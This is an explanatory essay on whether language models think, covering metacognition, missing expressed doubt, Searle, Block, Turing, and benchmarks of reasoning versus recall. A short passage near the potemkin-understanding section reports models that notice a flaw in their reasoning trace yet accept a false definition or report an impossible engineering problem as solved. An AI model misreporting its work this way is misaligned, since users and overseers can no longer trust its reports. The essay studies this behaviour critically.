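# Correct Answers Without Doubt: Whether Language Models Think, and What Their Missing Uncertainty Shows

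## How a language model answers, and the argument from missing doubt

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer questions about law, medicine, mathematics and history, often correctly, and seldom say they are unsure. By contrast, people with a shaky memory of a fact often hesitate, look it up or admit that they are guessing. Psychologists call the ability behind this behaviour metacognition, which means monitoring one's own mental processes and using the result to control them.

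Some critics of language models argue that if nothing in a model checks its answers, the model does not think, however often it is right. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold instead that reliably correct answers are good evidence of a mind, and that people rely on the same evidence when they judge whether others have minds. Knowing how a model gets from a question to an answer helps in weighing both positions.

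### From question to text

A tokenizer first splits the question into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A token need not mean anything by itself. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly encodes what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations.

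After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is a setting called the temperature; low values concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Software draws one token according to the resulting output probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs.

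The model acquires this ability by repeatedly predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text that people wrote. Developers adjust its billions of parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. If a model can name the capitals of the world, it is because doing so improved its predictions, not because someone entered them by hand.

After this first stage, a model continues documents and is poorly suited to conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Keller and Eisenmann describe two common steps. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. People then label its outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Automatic rewards can replace human labels where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. After post-training, the model's output probabilities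 reflect both how a document would be likely to continue and what raters and checking programs rewarded, including any preference raters had for confident or cautious wording.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before giving a final answer. They generate the trace by the same mechanism as before. Each token becomes part of the input for the next round, so an intermediate result can change the probabilities of everything after it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, such traces improve performance on various tasks that involve logic and relational reasoning. A trace can contain second thoughts, such as a rejected first guess, that do not appear in the final answer.

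### One answer, three places for doubt

Suppose someone asks a model to name the capital of Australia in one word. The model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Canberra", 0.15 to "Sydney" and 0.05 to everything else. (The numbers are invented, and the example treats each name as one token.) The software draws "Canberra", and the user sees only that word.

The words contain no doubt at all. A reader cannot tell this answer from one to which the model gave a probability of 0.999.

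The output probabilities show hesitation. If the user asked the same question a hundred times at a temperature of 1, the model would answer "Sydney" about fifteen times, so even someone who can't see the probabilities can detect the hesitation by repeating the question. But the software's settings can hide it. Canberra leads Sydney by about 5 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and by about 28 to 1 at 0.5. If the software always picks the most probable token, Sydney never appears.

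These numbers are an imperfect measure of doubt. The 0.80 is the probability that "Canberra" comes next in the text, not the probability that Canberra is the capital. The two may be close when the reply has to be one word. If the reply can be longer, the model might split its probability between "Canberra" and "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra", and that split would be only about phrasing.

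Doubt could also be present in the activations. The model computes its output probabilities from them, so they contain all the information in the probabilities and may contain more. Some pattern in the activations might differ between facts that appeared thousands of times in training and facts that the model is piecing together from weak associations. That pattern could remain even if post-training had raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.99. Researchers would have to examine the activations experimentally to find out whether such patterns exist, because the printed word and the probabilities can't settle it.

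### What "cognition" and "metacognition" mean

The argument from missing doubt concerns thinking, and researchers disagree about the terms used to discuss it. The journal Current Biology asked eleven researchers what they understood by cognition and published their widely differing answers as *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019). The philosopher Tim Bayne doubted that any single definition could cover all legitimate uses and proposed that cognitive processes are those that involve concepts. Barbara Webb, who studies perception and action in animals and robots, described cognition as the ability to use a model, for instance to look ahead through possible actions. Facchin, in *Why can’t we say what cognition is*, argues that cognitive science cannot currently give a set of conditions that picks out all and only the cases of cognition.

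A working definition of "cognition" is still possible. The psychologist Richard Byrne, another of the eleven, uses the word for all the activities that acquire, store, retrieve and process information, conscious or not. This report uses it in the same broad sense, which makes it easy to discuss models, people and animals together. But saying that a language model has cognition in this sense proves very little, because a language model plainly processes information.

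The dispute has content only if "thinking" means something narrower. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, separates a liberal use of "cognition", close to Byrne's, from a conservative one that involves reasoning, beliefs and desires. Her example is the rook that drops stones into a tube of water to raise a floating worm within reach. The bird handles information in an adaptive way, but she thinks this gives us no more reason to credit it with reasoning than to credit a rat that presses a lever for food. She writes that trouble arises when people confuse the two senses. Critics of language models deny them something like cognition in the conservative sense, so pointing out that the models process information doesn't answer the critics.

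Metacognition has a more settled definition, at least for people. The developmental psychologist John Flavell described it in a 1979 article as knowledge and cognition about cognition. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) turned the idea into a framework with two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as memorising or recalling, and the meta level contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level to the meta level; in control, it flows down and changes what the object level does. Nelson and Narens compare the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. A student preparing for an exam monitors when she judges how well she knows a page, and exercises control when she decides, as a result, to reread it.

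A mechanism can monitor a system without controlling it. Nelson and Narens imagine a spy-like mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it.

In the Canberra example, the 0.15 probability on Sydney belongs to the object level because it is part of how the model produces the answer. Monitoring would require a further process that takes in this uncertainty, or something correlated with it, and estimates how good the answer is. Control would require that the estimate change what the model does, for example by leading it to print "probably Canberra" or run a web search. An observer can therefore measure uncertainty in a system that does not monitor itself, so a spread in the output probabilities would not refute a critic who says that models lack metacognition.

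Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope, which an astronomer may trust as a clear view of the sky but a student of optics examines for distortions. Like the student of optics, they treat what people say about their own minds as data to explain, which may leave things out or add things that are not there. The same approach suits a language model's output, whether or not it includes a phrase like "I'm fairly sure".

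*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on what metacognition means for language models. Some researchers use the word for any reflection on a draft followed by a revision, while others reserve it for the ability to judge one's competence from internal representations. The findings conflict as well. Some of the studies it cites suggest reflective behaviour that resembles metacognition, and others conclude that models are far from judging confidence effectively.

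### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument from missing doubt runs as follows.

1. Language models' answers seldom express doubt.
2. Where an answer expresses no doubt, nothing monitors that answer.
3. What does not monitor itself does not think.

Therefore models produce their correct answers without thinking, and correct answers are no sign of thought.

Each premise needs a different kind of support. Anyone with a large enough sample of answers can check how often they express doubt. Inferring a lack of self-monitoring from a lack of expressed doubt is harder to support, because it requires a conclusion about the inside of the model, which could answer "Canberra" whether or not some internal process had registered Sydney as a possible answer. The claim that thinking requires self-monitoring is a philosophical one about minds in general, so it has to hold for people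 and animals too.

Models seldom express doubt, but they do sometimes print "I'm not sure". If the absence of expressed doubt shows that nothing monitors the answer, a hedge might seem to show that something does. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why hedges are not evidence of monitoring.

### The critics' own case

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) supply such an explanation in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the strongest recent argument of this kind. They divide human judgement into seven stages and pair each with a proposed counterpart in a language model. The sixth stage is metacognition. They write that people detect conflicts and errors, estimate their confidence and sometimes suspend judgement, and that even young children can acknowledge that they do not know something. They claim that "LLMs lack metacognition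 entirely". In their account, models have no internal monitors for uncertainty or likely error and cannot track how reliable their own representations are. They also hold that when a model prints "I'm not sure", the phrase is a linguistic construction with no confidence signal behind it. Experimenters can test this claim by comparing hedges with measurements from inside the model.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues derive this from how the models work. They describe text generation as a walk through a network of tokens, in which each token is drawn according to its probability given the text so far. The same procedure draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, without marking which is which. Changing the temperature only alters how the walk explores the probabilities. On this account, hallucination, the confident production of false statements, is an expected result of the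 design. They also hold that a model must always produce an output: "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." But a model can print "I don't know", so the strength of this argument depends on whether such a reply can count as withholding judgement, a question for tests of abstention.

They do not make the full three-premise argument. They come close to the observation about missing doubt when they call models notoriously reluctant to admit ignorance. They also assert that models do not monitor themselves, but they base this on the architecture and the training objective. The inference that a model did not monitor an answer because the answer expresses no doubt is part of the reconstruction.

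So does the premise that thinking requires self-monitoring. Metacognition is only one of their seven fault lines, along with grounding in perception, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning and values. Their reason for saying that language models automate language and not cognition is that the models work on statistical regularities in text and do not represent the world. In their sequence of stages, people reason first and then evaluate the result metacognitively, which would suggest that reasoning can occur without the later check. But they also say that an awareness of the limits of one's knowledge guides human reasoning, so they don't fully separate reasoning from self-monitoring. Even so, refuting the three-premise argument would leave most of their case unaffected.

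Their conclusion about correct answers, however, is close to the one in the reconstruction. They coin the term "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, and they say that it persists even when a system is factually accurate.

Quattrociocchi and Capraro also cite behavioural evidence. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but their justifications drew on patterns of language, while people referred to facts, earlier events and experience. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Quattrociocchi and Capraro wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, adds that people frequently lowered their confidence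 or withheld a firm judgement on controversial sources with mixed evidence. Models tended to classify the same sources confidently, even when the input explicitly mentioned the uncertainty. This is good evidence that doubt is missing from the models' text where it belongs, but the comparison as described did not measure whether their output probabilities or activations differed between clear cases and sources with mixed evidence.

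### The view that correct answers are enough

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the same kind of exchange and reach the opposite conclusion. Their Hog Argument, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), begins with the observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers correctly. They then infer other mental capacities from these. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. If it dependably gives correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it has knowledge of that subject, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. A system that can select answers and actions to suit its goals can reason. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

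On this view, a single answer of "Canberra" would show that the model understood the question, but knowing geography requires reliably correct answers across a range of questions. Cappelen and Dever present these connections as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could in principle overturn, not as true by definition. Critics are most likely to reject the opening observation, because saying that the model "understands" already attributes to it much of what they deny. Cappelen and Dever expect this objection and reply at length. They point out that people are opaque too, and that we credit one another with rich mental lives without examining any neurons.

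They also name two mistakes they find common among sceptics. One is to conclude that a model is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text, which they liken to calling a van Gogh painting just pigment in oil. Keller and Eisenmann similarly object to arguments that dismiss machine cognition because the training objective is simple. The other mistake is to treat poor performance as proof that a capacity is absent. Children make things up and assert things without evidence, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. By the same reasoning, a model might think and still sound too sure of itself. Cappelen and Dever then answer objections that models lack eight things, including embodiment, justification and goals. Self-monitoring is not among the eight, so the argument from missing doubt gives them a further objection to answer.

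A less sweeping claim is that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the Nature comment that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus were replying to. Johnson explains in a University of California article about the comment that Chen and colleagues assess models as we assess people, by increasingly demanding evidence of competence: ordinary conversation, then expert work such as olympiad mathematics, then revolutionary discoveries. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models met the first two standards. They don't require perfection or a human-like design, and they note that people count as intelligent despite having false memories and biases.

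The two camps therefore disagree about what could count as evidence. Cappelen and Dever think the details of a model's inner workings make no difference to whether it has beliefs or understands a question, and they would start with what it does in conversation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think matching human outputs is not enough. They want tests of the process behind the outputs, including tests of when a system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information or refuses to answer. But they base their own denial of metacognition on a general description of the architecture, which cannot show what a particular network has learned to compute about its own answers.

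## What a correct answer shows about understanding

Before any machine could give good answers, scholars were already arguing over whether such answers would be evidence of a mind. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. It would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted this demand in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and argued against it.

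Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

Turing's imitation game does not test whether answers are correct. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, then answers 105,621 without expressing any doubt. The answer is a hundred too low. Turing later remarks that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

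Turing took Jefferson to be demanding consciousness. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, he replied, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this conclusion by politely assuming that everyone thinks. Turing expected Jefferson to settle for a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the writer answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

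An exchange like this is better evidence than a single answer, because each question depends on the previous reply and the author can't prepare for all of them. But it meets only part of Jefferson's demand. It shows knowledge of the poem but not of having written it, since a well-read stranger could defend the line just as well. Whether thinking requires that kind of self-knowledge is a separate question.

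How much a conversation shows also depends on the judge. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who accepts a search engine's AI-written summary at face value has in effect judged the model to be a knowledgeable human, though an expert who knows where models tend to fail may not. Rapaport concludes that whether a model is intelligent matters less than whether people take it to be. That may be true of the social consequences, but it doesn't settle what the answers are evidence of.

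### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even perfect answers would not show understanding. He made this argument about a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it would say no, even though that isn't in the story, and the program could give the same answer.

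Searle imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies them only by their shapes. To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker. The argument has three premises:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules and answer as well as a native speaker.
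2. That person would still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A defender can say that he would then contain a second subsystem, which does understand. Searle replies that this subsystem doesn't know that any of the symbols refer to hamburgers. He says the only reason to believe it understands is that it gives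 good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

Searle is right that the systems reply needs more support than the answers themselves. But his own argument relies on the man's report that *he* doesn't understand Chinese, which is much weaker evidence about what millions of memorised rules represent when they work together. People can't report how their brains recognise a face, either. To settle the matter, we would need to know how the rules are organised and whether anything in them keeps track of hamburgers.

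Searle's argument also doesn't depend on whether the answers express doubt. If the man handed out the Chinese for "I'm not sure", he would still be following the rules. Anyone who accepts the argument should deny that language models understand even if they expressed doubt exactly when they should, so their missing doubt doesn't strengthen the argument.

### Block's lookup machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, published in 1981, accepts that a machine could be intelligent but argues that this depends on how it produces its answers. He asks the reader to imagine a team of programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random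 and prints the next line. It then searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far, and so on. The argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has that capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent. A clever pun in its output is one that a programmer thought of and typed in.

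Therefore intelligence is not simply that capacity, and how a system produces its replies matters too.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates, very roughly, that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. One could amend the definition to require sensible replies without an exponentially growing search, but anyone who did so would concede his point, because the amendment is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

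Block's reply succeeds against a definition of intelligence based on good answers, but it is weaker against someone who treats good answers as evidence of intelligence. No real computer can store 10^1500 conversations, so a real system that replies sensibly to whatever people ask must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

A program could hold a convincing conversation by unimpressive means. Block's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program of the 1960s, about two hundred lines long, which picked out key words and returned stock phrases. If a user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a moderate store of conversations combined with many such tricks might do as well as most people, since people misread questions and get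 bored. Short, friendly exchanges therefore prove little, and testing for understanding requires long, unpredictable questioning that leaves less room for tricks.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish a system's competence (the capacity it has) from its performance (what it does on a given occasion). Block cites Noam Chomsky's claim that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although distraction, boredom and limited memory stop them in practice. Losing track of a 200-word sentence doesn't show that a person doesn't know English grammar.

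One error is to infer an ability from a single success. In Block's example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, White in one game and Black in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who saw only one of the boards would think he was a genius, but his excellent moves are not evidence that he can play chess.

The opposite error is to conclude from one failure that a model lacks a capacity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether a model can keep track of other people's beliefs. Someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to predict what this person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could pass the original test but fail when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many errors of this kind came from the model not working out that people can see into a transparent bag. Many of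 the errors disappeared when the researchers stated this explicitly, so those errors don't show that the model was unable to represent a false belief.

Tokenization can have a similar effect. A model may be able to count and still miscount the letters in "unhappiness", because it receives the word as three tokens rather than eleven letters.

People could use explanations like these to excuse any failure, so the explanations need to be tested. If some obstacle is hiding a capacity, removing the obstacle should improve performance, as it did with the transparent bag. If performance doesn't change, the simpler explanation is that the capacity is missing.

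A capacity can also be real even if it works differently from the human one. Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He writes that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". Turing had already raised the possibility that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Block objects to the lookup machine because it replays other people's thoughts, not because it differs from people. To apply his argument to language models, a critic has to show that they work by a similar process.

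### Defining a concept and using it

But differences from people also matter because they can make an exam misleading. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why a short exam works for people. Someone who understands haiku could in principle judge whether any poem is one, and no examiner can check every judgment. But people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A student who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

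Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. A set of questions is a "keystone" if a *human* could answer all of them correctly only by holding f\*, so a person who passes must understand the concept. The same inference works for a model only if models can misunderstand the concept in the same ways humans can. Otherwise a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have an interpretation other than f\*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of sham villages.

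Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept. If the definition was correct, the model then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme.

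The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Their actual failure rates at using the concepts were lower than the published figures, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on tasks where guessing would be right half the time. On those tasks, a score of 1 means the models did no better than chance. The table gives the average failure rates without the doubling.

| Task | Published score | Actual share of failures |
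|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Agreeing with its own example when shown it again | 0.22 | about 11% |
| Grading its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | about 31% |

The last two rows come from automated tests that also included two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. For the last row, once a model had answered an exam question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers in a separate query. Mancoridis and colleagues treat any disagreement between an answer and its grade as a sign of misunderstanding in one or the other. They call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers.

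A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, also undid the doubling, which gives failure rates on the grading test from 18% for Claude 3.5 to 43% for Gemini 2.0. The correction weakens the results but does not remove them. The 40% failure rate at producing examples was never doubled, and it is high for models that had just given correct definitions.

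A more serious weakness is the missing human comparison. The argument depends on the claim that people who can define these concepts can also use them, and Mancoridis and colleagues support it only with examples of errors that they think no such person would make. They grant that a student who recites the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times. To allow for this, they ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the exam. This helped only modestly, but they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do that only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

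They also conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts and not just mistaken ones. This fits GPT-4o, which disagreed with its own examples in about 32% of cases, but it fits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 much less well, because R1 disagreed with its own examples only about 2% of the time yet failed 52% of the editing tasks.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best models now fail to apply concepts less often, at least in some fields. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) classifies models' errors on quantum field theory problems. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. The strongest usually applied the right physics but miscalculated, answered a different question from the one asked, or gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem required. These problems require using concepts,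 not just defining them, so the strongest models' results are evidence against potemkin understanding in that field. But substituting a textbook result looks like recall taking the place of reasoning.

Models can make mistakes even about definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on deliberately falsified definitions of software terms. Every model accepted 69 of them, and in 62 of those the fault was structural, such as a missing phrase. One definition had a standby element take over when a failure occurs, but omitted that the failure has to be in the primary element. Many engineers might also miss that omission, so some of these cases may reflect poor proofreading more than poor understanding.

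Other cases from the same research are harder to excuse because the model identified the problem in its reasoning trace but accepted the definition anyway. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes much the same failure. In both, the model produced the relevant information but did not use it in its final answer.

### Matching the experts on different grounds

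The exams above can identify models that give some right answers and some wrong ones. A harder case is a model that agrees with experts but may base its judgements on something else. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues see such a case in their 2025 PNAS study, which compared how people and models rate news sources. The models' verdicts were similar to those of experts, according to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*. In a further experiment, people and models worked as agents, collecting information, selecting sources and reaching a decision step by step. The people used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural traces and on words associated with reputation or ideology.

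The university concludes that models pick up on key words and do not reason critically. The experiments support the claim about key words better than the claim about reasoning, because they compared verdicts, stated criteria and justifications, and a justification may not describe the computation that produced the verdict. The human criteria are not obviously better than the models'. Judging a site by its emotional tone is no closer to checking its facts than judging it by its reputation, and a careful reader might reasonably consider reputation.

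Still, agreement with experts is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. If a model rates a site as reliable because of words that usually go with a good reputation, it will be right as long as the reputation is deserved, but it could go wrong when a respected outlet publishes something false. Cases where reputation and content conflict could distinguish this model from one that weighs the content, since both can score well on ordinary sites.

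### Understanding as an ability or as an internal model

What counts as passing such a test depends on what understanding is. On one view, it is an ability. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of that language as rightly as we credit a person, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. Mancoridis and colleagues also define understanding as an ability. Under their definition, a system understands haiku if it judges every relevant text correctly, however it does so.

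On the other view, understanding requires an internal model of the subject. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from an idea common among philosophers of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. The paper distinguishes three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that unifies them.

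For the first level they cite research on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Researchers found a pattern in its activations, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest activations occurred only for this bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore helps to produce talk of the bridge rather than just accompanying it.

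This evidence concerns how the processing is organised, and Searle's argument and the systems reply both lack evidence of that kind. It won't persuade Searle, who holds that no program is sufficient for understanding, but it does count against the picture of a language model as a huge lookup table. By itself, a feature for the bridge shows only that the model brings different descriptions of the bridge together, not that it has its facts about the bridge right. Support for the higher levels comes mainly from studies of the circuits that connect features.

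Beckmann and Queloz do not claim that models always work this way, because the more sophisticated mechanisms share a network with memorised passages, statistics about word sequences and shallow shortcuts. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism produced a particular answer rather than whether models understand. Their account may explain potemkin understanding, because a model could reproduce a definition from memorised text and use a different, poorer mechanism to write the poem.

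Language models can succeed at a task without explaining it correctly, or explain it correctly without succeeding. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models improve the settings of a compiler, which translates code for a machine to run, and the settings used to train machine-learning systems. With the compiler, where the causes of good performance are mostly hidden, successful actions were 31 percentage points more common than correct explanations. With the training settings, where more is visible, correct explanations were 30 points more common than successful actions. The study covers only two domains, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point difference between them is 33 to 91 points. Still, the result is evidence against treating a good explanation as proof of practical ability, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori argues that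 understanding also requires the explanation to guide the action.

If understanding is an ability, then a system that would correctly answer every possible question about a subject, including questions that apply its concepts to new cases, understands that subject. No discovery about its internal workings could change that. But a system that has only been right on every exam so far may still have potemkin understanding.

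If understanding requires an internal model, even a perfect record of correct answers doesn't prove it, because Block's lookup machine would achieve the same record using only stored answers. In practice, such a record would still be strong evidence. The wider and less predictable the questions, the less a system of limited size could rely on stored answers, and the more likely it is to have learned how the ideas in the subject are related.

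Missing doubt would not count against a system that never made errors. Even if it monitored itself perfectly, it would find no reason to hedge, so its text could be identical to that of a system that never monitored itself. Real language models do make mistakes, so the revealing cases are those where a model is wrong, or likely to be wrong, and still doesn't hedge.

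## Whether correct answers come from reasoning or recall

A child can get from 7 × 8 to 56 in several ways. A child who has memorised the multiplication table recalls the answer. A child who has forgotten the answer can start from 7 × 7 = 49 and add 7, and can find 7 × 9 the same way. Another child might know only that the answer is even and in the fifties, and guess 56.

Reasoning here means deriving an answer by steps, such as adding another 7, that would also work on other cases. Recall reproduces a stored answer, so it works only for questions whose answers have been stored. The child who guesses relies on shortcuts, which are rules that often lead to the right answer but don't guarantee it.

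All three children write "56", and a language model's correct answers could likewise come from reasoning, recall or shortcuts. If they all came from recall, they would be poor evidence of thought, and the critics could make their case without mentioning missing doubt. If some come from reasoning, the critics have to explain why reasoning without self-monitoring shouldn't count as thinking.

### Changing the names, the numbers and the rules

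The usual test is to alter a problem that the model solves. Changing the names shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the method, and changing the numbers requires only a new calculation. Changing the rules makes the problem harder because the familiar answer becomes wrong.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu, Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where digits run from 0 to 8 and each column carries at nine. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9, although the column-by-column method is the same. Across eleven tasks with altered rules, performance generally fell but did not collapse. This suggests that GPT-4 uses both general methods and habits that work only under familiar conditions.

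Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made smaller changes in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), using GSM8K, a set of school word problems that had been public for years, so its answers could easily have got into training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models lost a few points at most.

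They also stressed how much a model's score varied from one set of versions to the next, but some variation is unavoidable. If a model solves 80% of such problems, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of up to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Among fifty sets, a few scores near 72% or 88% could occur by chance.

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details cut accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by up to 65 points for the weakest model. The models may have treated every number as relevant because school problems rarely contain useless information.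 But worked examples in the prompt helped little, which makes it more likely that these models were matching the problem to a familiar pattern of operations.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its replies

In 2025 several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues), which tested models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

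On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat models that write a reasoning trace. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the five-disk tower but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

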